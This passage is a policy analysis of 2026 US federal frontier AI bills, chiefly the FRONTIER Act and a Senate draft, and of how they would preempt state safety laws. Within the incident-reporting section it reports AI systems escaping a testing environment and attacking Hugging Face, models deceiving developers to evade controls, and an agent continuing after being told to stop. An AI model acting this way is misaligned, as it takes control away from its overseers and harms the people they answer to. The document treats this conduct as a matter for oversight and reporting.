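Trahan also told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is a moratorium, and that she would accept preemption only with "the strongest possible federal standard." Bullock mainly tried to determine whether the draft met that condition.

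### Bullock's verdict

Bullock considered the draft's safety provisions the best federal framework proposed so far. He thought serious national security risks from AI could arrive within ten years, and possibly within two. He argued that only the federal government has the resources to deal with them, but that an agency cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. He therefore wanted Congress to start building up CAISI now, even if its first duties resembled those in state law.

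He also valued the power to write detailed rules, which the state laws mostly lack. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general framework describing its safety practices, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents. Illinois has a similar problem with audits, because its act only requires auditors to follow accepted practices and show competence. Bullock expected auditors there to compete to please developers, as he later predicted they would under Anthropic's October bill. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI could write rules on conflicts of interest and on what an audit must examine.

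These benefits depend on officials who want to use their powers. Bullock conceded that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, but thought the powers were still worth having in law in case the administration changed its mind. If it did not, the public would have only the statute's basic duties, which are close to what the states already require, and the states could not make up for a weak federal effort.

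This is largely why Bullock considered the draft net-negative as written. He worried less about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when more capable models could make stronger rules politically possible. States have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress blocked state laws and then failed to improve its own, the country could be stuck indefinitely with a framework designed in 2026. He also thought it politically unwise to threaten popular child safety laws in a bill with no child safety provisions of its own.

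Bullock's main fix was to limit preemption to the areas the draft itself regulates. Congress would displace state laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, incident reporting and audits, and leave other state AI laws alone. Some commentators thought the draft already did this. Bullock doubted that a court would read it that way, but suggested that if the sponsors did, they could say so in an amendment and win over much of the opposition. He also wanted whistleblower protection for warnings about serious but lawful dangers, and a clear penalty for developers whose safeguards fail an audit. Trahan's office indicated that it might accept both additions.

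Bullock was nearly as critical of opponents who rejected the draft outright. He asked which bill was adequate if this one was not, and cited the Fable 5 order as a sign of how the government would handle dangerous models without a law. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

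## The FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' draft

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and the four colleagues who had joined them in June introduced part of their draft as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would require frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and would let the commerce secretary order a dangerous model off the market. It would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but would do so permanently. In September, Reuters described a Senate proposal that also included a power to block models, though the senators had not published a text.

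### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts companies by size. Each tier has the duties of the tiers below it as well as its own.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
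| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months |

A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report if it released a model, whereas it would have had no disclosure duties under the June draft. The laboratory would still not need a safety framework, because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. Dean Ball's bill and Anthropic's June framework would have required one, because high spending alone met their financial tests.

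The July bill would place lighter requirements on medium-sized developers than the June draft. Suppose a company called Harbor AI earned $700 million and spent $2 billion on AI in each of the past three years. The June draft would have required it to hire a licensed auditor every six months to judge whether its safety framework was good enough. Under the July bill, Harbor would need only a yearly check that it had followed the framework. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), welcomed the focus on a "handful of companies".

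The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This seems to conflict with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that capture the developers who present catastrophic risk. As under Ball's bill, only Congress could extend the law to a company below the thresholds.

### Reports, frameworks and audits

The sponsors call the transparency report a model card. As under SB 53, it would give basic facts about the model and describe the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. It would have to cover only assessments made under a safety framework, so a small developer with no framework could probably leave most of that part blank.

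A developer that released a model confidentially for security reasons could send the report to the Commerce Department and delay publishing it until a wider release. This would suit a company that wanted selected customers to fix their software before attackers learned what a new model could do.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. The framework would have to cover nine subjects, including risk thresholds, decisions about internal use and the security of unreleased weights. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The June draft included a similar power, which Bullock had valued because California lacks one.

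The developer would have to comply with its own framework and justify any material change within 30 days. Harbor could still delete its promise to test for biological weapons, but it would have to explain the deletion publicly, and the remaining text would have to meet the federal minimum. Harbor could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, whereas the state frontier laws only require developers to keep one.

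The yearly audit follows the Illinois act closely, including its rules on auditor independence and its 30-day deadline for publishing the results.

Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate for both released and internally used models. The test for adequacy, carried over from the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that speeds up cancer research could therefore pass with a level of biological risk that would fail a less useful model. The bill gives no method for weighing benefits against risk, so much would depend on the Under Secretary's rules and the assessor's judgement.

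Suppose Harbor grows into the top tier and its assessor reports that the filter against biological weapons fails. Harbor has 14 days to say what it will do, and the assessor has another week to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessor's report, Harbor must send the findings and the assessor's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary. Harbor can be fined for skipping any of these steps, but the FRONTIER Act contains no penalty for having a bad filter, the same gap Bullock found in the June draft. The government would have to use its emergency power instead.

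The assessments might also start late. The June draft required the first audit within a year of enactment, but under the July bill the year starts when the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with capacity to take on a client. The Under Secretary must write licensing rules within 180 days but has no deadline for granting a licence, so an administration that disliked the assessments could delay them indefinitely by not granting any licences.

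As in the June draft, a violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. A large developer that failed to register its owners and contacts would pay $10,000 a day. State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports could still sue, and a federal lawsuit would still pause their case. They could resume it if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it.

The sponsors left out some useful parts of the June draft. The bill creates a confidential channel through which anyone can report a critical safety incident, but it does not protect employees from retaliation. It also authorises no budget for the Under Secretary's work beyond fees to cover the cost of registration, whereas the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

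### The emergency power

The June draft gave the government no clear power to stop a dangerous model. Section 8 of the July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's June framework had let legislators choose between agency orders and court orders, and the bill's sponsors chose agency orders.

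The term "imminent catastrophic risk" sounds stricter than its definition. It means "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster above a certain size. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster does not have to be close. A court might still expect more urgency, since Congress would have chosen the word "imminent" for a reason.

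An assessor who found that inadequate safeguards had created such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. Suppose Harbor's assessor does so, and on March 1 the secretary serves a provisional order that takes the model off the market. The secretary would normally have to give Harbor notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if there were no time.

Harbor has until March 11 to request a hearing before the secretary or an official the secretary chooses. If it requests one on the last day, the decision is due by April 10. The provisional order lapses on April 15 at the latest unless the secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew the final order, but must make a new finding of imminent risk each time.

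Harbor cannot ask a court to review the order until the order is final, unless Harbor argues that the law is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the court must uphold it unless it is arbitrary or unlawful. Harbor could therefore lose six weeks of sales to a mistaken order before a judge considered the evidence. But a dangerous model would stay off the market during the dispute, which is the main reason to let an agency act first. If Harbor ignored the order, it could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

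The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have helped Anthropic in June, when the administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, but officials could have replied that they acted for a different reason.

### Limits on state law

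Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks and how developers manage them;
- outside audits and verification related to those risks;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

States could still enforce generally applicable laws, regulate the companies and people who deploy or use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI.

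This is much narrower than the June draft's bar on state laws about AI development. It largely follows Bullock's advice to displace only laws on subjects that the bill regulates, and to leave child safety laws alone. The drawback is that the limits on state laws no longer expire after three years. The federal duties no longer expire either, so the public would keep them if Congress failed to act in 2029.

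The clause has two flaws. It leaves "new" undefined, as Ball's bill did, so California could argue that SB 53 survives. The sponsors want a different result, since their announcement promises a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork. The clause also protects developers of any AI model, while the federal duties start at 10²⁶ operations. So a state could not make a developer below that threshold report a theft of its model weights, and no federal rule would require it either.

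### Critical safety incidents

Under the July bill, a developer would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The June draft allowed 15 days for ordinary incidents, as California does.

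The bill defines more events as incidents than either California's law or Anthropic's June 2026 framework.

| Event | SB 53 | Anthropic, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Reportable without injury | Reportable without injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Reportable without injury |
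| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable without injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Reportable without injury, in similar terms | Same as SB 53 |

The week the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". She was evidently referring to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. Under the bill's loss-of-control provision, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack even though nobody was hurt. The public might not have learned of it from the government, because these reports would be confidential and the yearly summary for Congress would be anonymised.

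The bill does not define loss of control. If an AI agent kept running for ten minutes after an engineer told it to stop, Harbor would have three days to decide whether that was a loss of control. California's injury requirement excludes most such cases, but it also excludes incidents that are serious warnings. The Under Secretary could reduce the confusion by publishing examples.

### How much came from companies

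The bill's wording in the row on deceptive models closely matches Anthropic's, but both could have come from state law. The June draft had no such category. Anthropic published a framework with one six days later, and the July bill then included it in almost the same terms. California had already enacted nearly identical wording in September 2025, and New York and Illinois use much the same definition.

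State law is also the more likely source of much of the rest. The 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" test match the Illinois act, as the yearly audit does. New York and Illinois already require large developers to file ownership details. The transparency report includes most of the five basic facts that Andreessen Horowitz wanted developers to disclose, but SB 53 had already required similar information.

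The preemption clause is better evidence of borrowing. Ball's October 2025 bill would also have forbidden states to "adopt or enforce" laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, and it used the same spending threshold of $1 billion over 36 months. The state frontier laws do not contain that threshold, and state legislators had no reason to limit other states. Ball had joined OpenAI 17 days before the sponsors introduced their bill, but his text had been public since October, so anyone could have copied it. OpenAI had asked for a much broader preemption clause in its blueprint.

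The bill gives each company only part of what it requested. OpenAI would get published frameworks, yearly audits and a national rule, but not the mandatory CAISI testing or whistleblower protection it proposed. Anthropic would get a blocking power and outside assessments of whether safeguards are adequate. But its framework would have covered models trained with a tenth of the computing power the bill requires, and would have tied fines to a company's global revenue. The bill also has no equivalent of Anthropic's public risk report, although a very large developer would have to publish a redacted version of its assessor's findings.

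The sponsors do not credit any company. Representative Scott Peters thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates for improving the June draft. His account is consistent with the narrower preemption clause, but it does not rule out that companies made suggestions privately.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was discussing a bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's Commerce Committee, also commented on the legislation. The bill's terms are known mainly from a September 11 Reuters report, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), which relied on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed source. Three days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that no bill text had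 appeared.

According to Rozen's sources, the bill would have three main parts:

- **A duty of care.** Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- **A blocking power.** The government could stop the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have.
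- **Limits on state law.** States could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks, such as someone using a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

A duty of care could go further than disclosure. If Harbor published a report admitting that its biological weapons filter was weak, it would have met a duty to disclose. Under a duty of care, the commerce secretary could ask why Harbor had not built a better filter. But a general duty is hard to apply without agreed standards. Harbor would argue that its filter was as good as its competitors', and someone would have to decide whether that was reasonable. The reports do not explain who would decide, what the penalties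 would be, or whether injured people could sue.

The reported terms also do not require developers to publish a safety framework or system card. The negotiators may have planned such a requirement, but if they did not, their bill could have blocked state disclosure rules on biological weapons without replacing them with federal ones. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act pairs its limits on state disclosure laws with federal disclosure rules for frontier developers.

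The senators' public statements show that they disagreed on the subject of the bill. Cruz wrote that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing, and she wanted it to cover cyberattacks. Stan said the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

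One of Rozen's sources was a lobbyist involved in the negotiations, so at least one outside interest took part, though the report does not name the lobbyist's client. Like the Senate proposal, Anthropic's October draft bill combines a blocking power, a role for the courts and limits on state law. This similarity does not show who influenced whom, because Politico obtained Anthropic's draft a month after Reuters described the Senate talks, and either side could have circulated its ideas earlier.

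### Positions and status in December 2026

No leading AI company seems to have publicly endorsed or opposed either measure. Their silence on the Senate proposal is understandable because there was no text to judge. The FRONTIER Act had been public since July, but to support it, each company would have had to accept some terms it had argued against, and opposing it would have been awkward while they were asking Congress for a national law.

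Civil society groups have also written much less about the July bill than about the June draft. In August, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which had criticised the June draft, argued in Fortune (2026) that a federal framework would provide much-needed "statutory clarity". This argument supports federal legislation in general, but not necessarily the July bill. Bullock's objections to the June draft would apply less strongly to the July bill, because states would keep far more of their authority. He would presumably still object that the bill lacks whistleblower protection and a penalty for inadequate safeguards.

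Even the sponsors were not fully satisfied with the bill. Representative Suhas Subramanyam described it as imperfect but capable of passing, and called the danger from frontier models a "four-alarm fire." On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, who had introduced his own transparency bill in March, pressed House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

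On July 23, the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no progress in the seven weeks that followed.

The Senate talks lost momentum within days. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce their bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 29, the talks had reached a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote on changes to the bill would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. He had already cancelled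 one committee meeting for such a vote before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

White House opposition made agreement harder. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump remained opposed to regulation. In October, Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

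As of early December, Congress had enacted neither the FRONTIER Act nor a Senate bill, and the negotiators do not appear to have released a text. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

With the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, Cruz would lose the Commerce Committee chairmanship, and Cantwell would be the obvious successor. Her demand for testing by the national laboratories could become the starting point for the next Senate bill. In the House, Trahan would be in the majority, but so would the Democrats who had rejected the June draft within hours. Trump could still veto any bill Congress passed.

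## Whether the proposals would displace stricter state laws

No federal law has displaced the three state frontier AI laws. The five proposals from outside government differ widely in how they would treat state law.

| Proposal | What developers would publish | Who would check | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Safety framework, system cards, certificate of compliance | The developer itself | Not mentioned |
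| Ball, October 2025 | Safety framework, model specification | The developer itself; the FTC enforces | States lose some powers over developers in four subjects for three years |
| a16z, December 2025 | Five basic facts about each model | Not specified | Congress leads on development; states police harmful use |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings | A yearly auditor, CAISI and certified assessors | Federal law displaces state laws on the same frontier risks |
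| Anthropic, June 2026 | Safety framework, system cards, risk reports | An independent evaluator and a government agency | No preemption unless federal law is at least as strong as the proposal |

When a federal law displaces a state law, the public loses protection only if the federal law replaces the state's rules with weaker ones or with none.

### Five kinds of state law

If Congress enacted each proposal as written, these would be the likely results for five kinds of state law, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

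| State law | Anthropic, 2025 | Ball | a16z | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Survives | New laws probably displaced; existing laws unclear | Probably displaced | Displaced | Displaced only by a strong federal law |
| Yearly outside audit | Survives | Unclear | Probably displaced | Displaced | Unclear, even under a strong federal law |
| Training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Survives | Unclear | Probably displaced | Probably survives | Survives |
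| Child-safety rule for chatbots | Survives | Depends on the rule | Survives, unless it dictates how to build the model | Survives | Survives |
| Negligence suit | Survives | Probably survives | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |

All five state rules would remain in force under Anthropic's 2025 outline because it has no preemption clause and a developer could comply with the federal and state rules at the same time.

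OpenAI's blueprint would clearly displace any state requirement to publish a safety framework. The public would lose little at first, because OpenAI wants Congress to enact nearly the same requirement nationally.

Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap could weaken public protections much more. The firm wants Congress to "take the lead" on model development, which might still let states add requirements. But it also wants a national transparency standard and predictable rules for developers, and it would get neither if every state could demand its own documents. If the roadmap is therefore read as overriding state requirements, five basic facts would replace the ten topics that SB 53 requires a framework to cover, and no other proposal would so clearly substitute a weak federal rule for a strict state one.

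Ball's bill would replace state framework requirements with a detailed federal requirement for the companies that spend the most, but it has no equivalent of the transparency report that California requires with each new model. If the bill's bar on state laws covers existing ones, which Ball left unclear, the public would lose those reports for three years. California could argue, though, that requiring a company to describe its tests does not regulate how it tests.

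The four subjects in Ball's bill do not mention audits. The Illinois act requires a developer to hire an auditor and publish a summary of the findings. A court might treat only the publication requirement as a disclosure mandate. Illinois could then still require the audit, but could not make the developer publish the summary.

OpenAI would replace the Illinois audit with a similar federal one. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, the Illinois audit might remain in force even if Congress passed a strong federal law, because the auditor mainly checks whether a company kept its promises. Anthropic did not suggest that Congress might take over that function.

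OpenAI's clause would probably not preempt AB 2013, which covers training data, because that law is not aimed at catastrophic risk. But the clause might preempt a state law requiring developers to disclose whether they had trained a model on virus research, because the purpose of that law would be to reduce biological risk.

Ball's definition of disclosure mandates does not mention training data, but he introduces his examples with "including", so the list is open-ended. The safety framework he proposes would cover a company's controls on the "provenance of datasets". A novelist could learn from it how a company tracks its sources, but not whether her books were among them. Under Andreessen Horowitz's proposal, she would learn only what period the data covered.

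The roadmap's effect on AB 2013 depends on what counts as regulating development. Trahan's office thought the June House draft, which also used the word "development," would displace AB 2013. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a broad ban on state regulation of "AI development" could also make Colorado's AI Act and California's privacy rules on automated decisions unenforceable, though neither is mainly about frontier safety.

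OpenAI and Anthropic would leave child safety to the states. a16z would too, but it also suggests federal rules requiring parental controls, protocols for suicidal users and a notice telling children that a chatbot is not human. It does not say whether states could require more on those points.

Under Ball's bill, the result would depend on what the state wanted to regulate:

- A rule requiring a chatbot to tell children that it is an AI would be a disclosure mandate.
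- A rule against designs that encourage compulsive use would fall under mental health.
- A ban on sexual content would probably fall outside all four subjects, unless a court saw it as a way to prevent psychological harm.

Even the first two would lose force only where they regulated how a developer builds, trains, tests or releases its model.

The 2026 Anthropic framework most clearly preserves negligence suits, because following the federal rules would not even create a presumption that a company had acted properly. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", but that position would still allow a narrower one.

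Andreessen Horowitz would let state courts hear injury claims but wants judges to consider a company's good-faith safeguards, measured against best practice for its industry and size. If someone sued Harbor AI, a hypothetical company with 20 employees, over an attack that its model had helped to plan, Harbor could argue that its testing was normal for a company of that size. The court would still hear the case, but the plaintiff would find it harder to win.

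Ball clearly wanted negligence suits to continue, and his bill describes tort law as better suited to AI than fixed regulations. The drafting is less clear, because one clause protects generally applicable laws only if they "do not impose obligations on developers with respect to model development". Harbor could argue that a verdict faulting it for training its model carelessly imposes such an obligation. It would probably lose, because another clause protects generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

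Anthropic's October draft bill would have displaced state framework and audit duties without the strong federal regime that its June framework demanded.

### What the authors wanted

Ball, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI all openly wanted to limit state laws. It is harder to tell whether they wanted the same rules in every state or weaker rules.

The stated purpose of Ball's bill includes avoiding "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations", so he objected to state rules being cautious as well as varied. In his essay, he described transparency as a "modest" burden on companies in exchange for three years of preemption. But he had supported SB 53, and he wanted the federal disclosure duties to remain in force after the limits on states ended.

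Andreessen Horowitz's record suggests more clearly that it wants weaker rules. The firm backed the ten-year moratorium and first proposed its five facts as an alternative to more demanding disclosure bills. It cites the cost to start-ups, but the state frontier laws already exempt most of them.

The roadmap gave states more room to regulate AI than the moratorium did, possibly in response to political resistance. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reported that nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter opposing limits on state AI laws. A South Carolina Republican wrote the letter, so the resistance did not come only from Democrats.

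OpenAI's position has changed more. In March 2025, it warned that state laws risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit bill before it passed the legislature in May 2026, as Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) reports. OpenAI published its blueprint the following month, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*.

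A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The proposal put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI warned that the proposal would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

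OpenAI's resistance is consistent with Lehane's request in July that states pass laws that mirror one another and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. An evaluation every four months would depart from the other states' laws and would probably count as a highly technical review. OpenAI seems to accept strict rules more readily when several states share them, although its September endorsements in California show that it will sometimes support a state that goes first.

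Lehane's July essay also called Obernolte and Trahan's work "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. This qualified praise suggests that OpenAI could accept a federal law that displaced the state frontier laws, even if it did not give CAISI the mandatory testing role OpenAI had requested.

OpenAI's president has donated to a group campaigning for preemption, which shows that he takes the issue seriously but not how strict he wants the national rules to be.

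Anthropic's conduct in the states suggests the opposite, at least until October. It supported the California and New York disclosure laws, then the Illinois audit requirement, and was evidently more favourable to the Massachusetts proposal than its rivals were. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED in July that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

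Anthropic gave up little by making its early endorsements. When it backed SB 53, Amodei said the company already did what the bill required, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Rules that match a company's own habits can also burden its competitors. WIRED noted that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mistral might soon earn enough to come under them. Anthropic's Massachusetts position is better evidence of sincerity, because evaluations every four months would be more frequent than the six-monthly risk reports it had proposed.

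Even so, Anthropic has never wanted states to have every power. Its endorsement of SB 53 said that the federal government was better placed than "a patchwork of state regulations" to address frontier safety (Anthropic, 2025). Fernandez told WIRED that only the federal government should be able to block unsafe models, though he said the company's thinking was still evolving. Fernandez's position is hard to reconcile with the June framework, which says that states should keep "full authority to legislate" until there is a strong federal law, but it fits the October draft, which would have stopped states from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

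The draft is the strongest evidence that Anthropic would trade away stricter state laws for less than it had publicly demanded. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the June ideas in the form of a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see enacted. Mowshowitz objected that a draft bill still sets the starting terms for negotiations. His objection is persuasive, since a company that starts with weak terms will probably end with weaker ones. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

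OpenAI and Anthropic are willing to leave child safety to the states, but their motives are unclear. WIRED observed that frontier companies had put far less political effort into state laws on chatbots and children than into laws on catastrophic risk. They may respect the states' authority, or they may not want a fight over popular laws.

### When a weak standard works like a moratorium

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, makes the broadest argument against such proposals. Its *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues that weak federal standards written by industry "effectively function as a moratorium" because they stop states from passing strict ones. It was written before the White House published its recommendation in March 2026 and urged closer scrutiny of that document.

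The moratorium argument fits some proposals much better than others. If Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap bars states from regulating development, it comes closest to a moratorium on frontier safety laws, because the five facts it would have developers disclose give no information about safety. Ball's bill would work like a temporary moratorium on state pricing and discrimination rules for AI developers, because it offers no specific federal replacement for them. The argument applies much less to safety frameworks, for which the bill has its own rules.

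OpenAI's blueprint would start with a federal standard close to the strictest of the three state frontier laws, so it would hardly be a moratorium at first. It could become one later if Congress did not update the law. Even after ten years without an update, OpenAI's clause would bar Massachusetts from requiring evaluations every four months.

A weak federal law could also reduce the pressure for a better one. Hashim made this argument about Anthropic's October draft, which he thought could prevent stronger rules and end an unusually good opportunity to regulate AI.

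AI Now's emphasis on who wrote the standards is less persuasive, because companies have influenced state laws too. CSIS found that state, European and voluntary rules developed together, with advice from many of the same experts and the same few companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Who wrote a federal law also doesn't determine how well it protects people or whether it blocks state laws.

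One reply to AI Now is that preemption can be conditional. President Trump was urging Congress to override state rules when Anthropic published its June framework. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company wanted a "rigorous" federal law first. OpenAI also wants a federal framework in place before Congress preempts state laws.

These conditions don't bind Congress, which could adopt the preemption and weaken everything else, or the companies, as Anthropic's October draft showed. But because the conditions are public, critics can point to them when a company departs from them. Critics of the October draft could compare it with the June framework, and within days Anthropic had promised changes.

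The other reply is that developing a frontier model is a national activity. Ball's bill and Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap both rely on the fact that models cross state lines, and Lehane argued that states should not in effect make national security decisions for the whole country. He has a good point about tests that need classified information, which states generally can't obtain, but none of the five state laws compared above requires such a test. The fact that AI development is national is a reason for Congress to act, but it does not justify a weak standard. Congress could set strict national rules or let states add to the federal ones.

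### How much stricter law there was to displace

AI Now's argument also assumes that states would pass strict standards if Congress let them. The record up to June 2026 only partly supports this. CSIS compared six state bills and found that the ones closest to what companies already did had become law, while the most demanding had stalled or lost their strictest provisions.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it, and none of the later California, New York, Illinois or Michigan bills that CSIS examined included this requirement. New York legislators removed outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a ban on deploying high-risk models from the RAISE Act. California added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Michigan's bill still required outside evaluation but was not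 close to passing.

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" that moved other states towards California's version. The shift had begun earlier. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment observed that the three leading state bills already focused on transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Most of these proposals appeared when there were few strict state frontier laws to displace. No governor had signed one when Anthropic published its 2025 outline. Only SB 53 had been signed when Ball's proposal appeared, and Andreessen Horowitz published its roadmap just before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The state laws are stricter than OpenAI's blueprint mainly in details, such as New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and the duty to justify redactions.

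This weakens the charge that the proposals would displace a large body of strict safety law, but it doesn't show that the existing rules are adequate, because laws that copy industry practice also copy its faults. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological terrorism. It also cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management, in which the highest score was 34%.

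Companies also helped keep the state laws modest. CSIS attributes the loss of outside evaluation partly to industry opposition and thinks the same opposition probably helped defeat rules against deploying dangerous models. A company that fought a strict state bill can't reasonably use the bill's defeat as proof that states never wanted strict rules.

The pattern had also begun to change by the summer of 2026. Illinois kept its mandatory audit. Virginia and Connecticut had enacted versions of the independent verification model that later appeared in the June House draft. A CSIS analysis covering developments through June found that Massachusetts's S. 2630 left outside evaluation optional, but by August the state's Senate was considering evaluations every four months.

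A federal ceiling would matter most for laws that states have only begun to consider, such as bans on releasing dangerous models. CSIS expects the case for these bans to grow stronger as systems like Anthropic's Mythos become more common. Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos in April 2026, but no state or federal law required it to, and another company might have released the model to everyone. New York once considered a ban on such releases. If Congress enacted OpenAI's blueprint first, New York could not revive that proposal, and CAISI would have no power to block such a release either.
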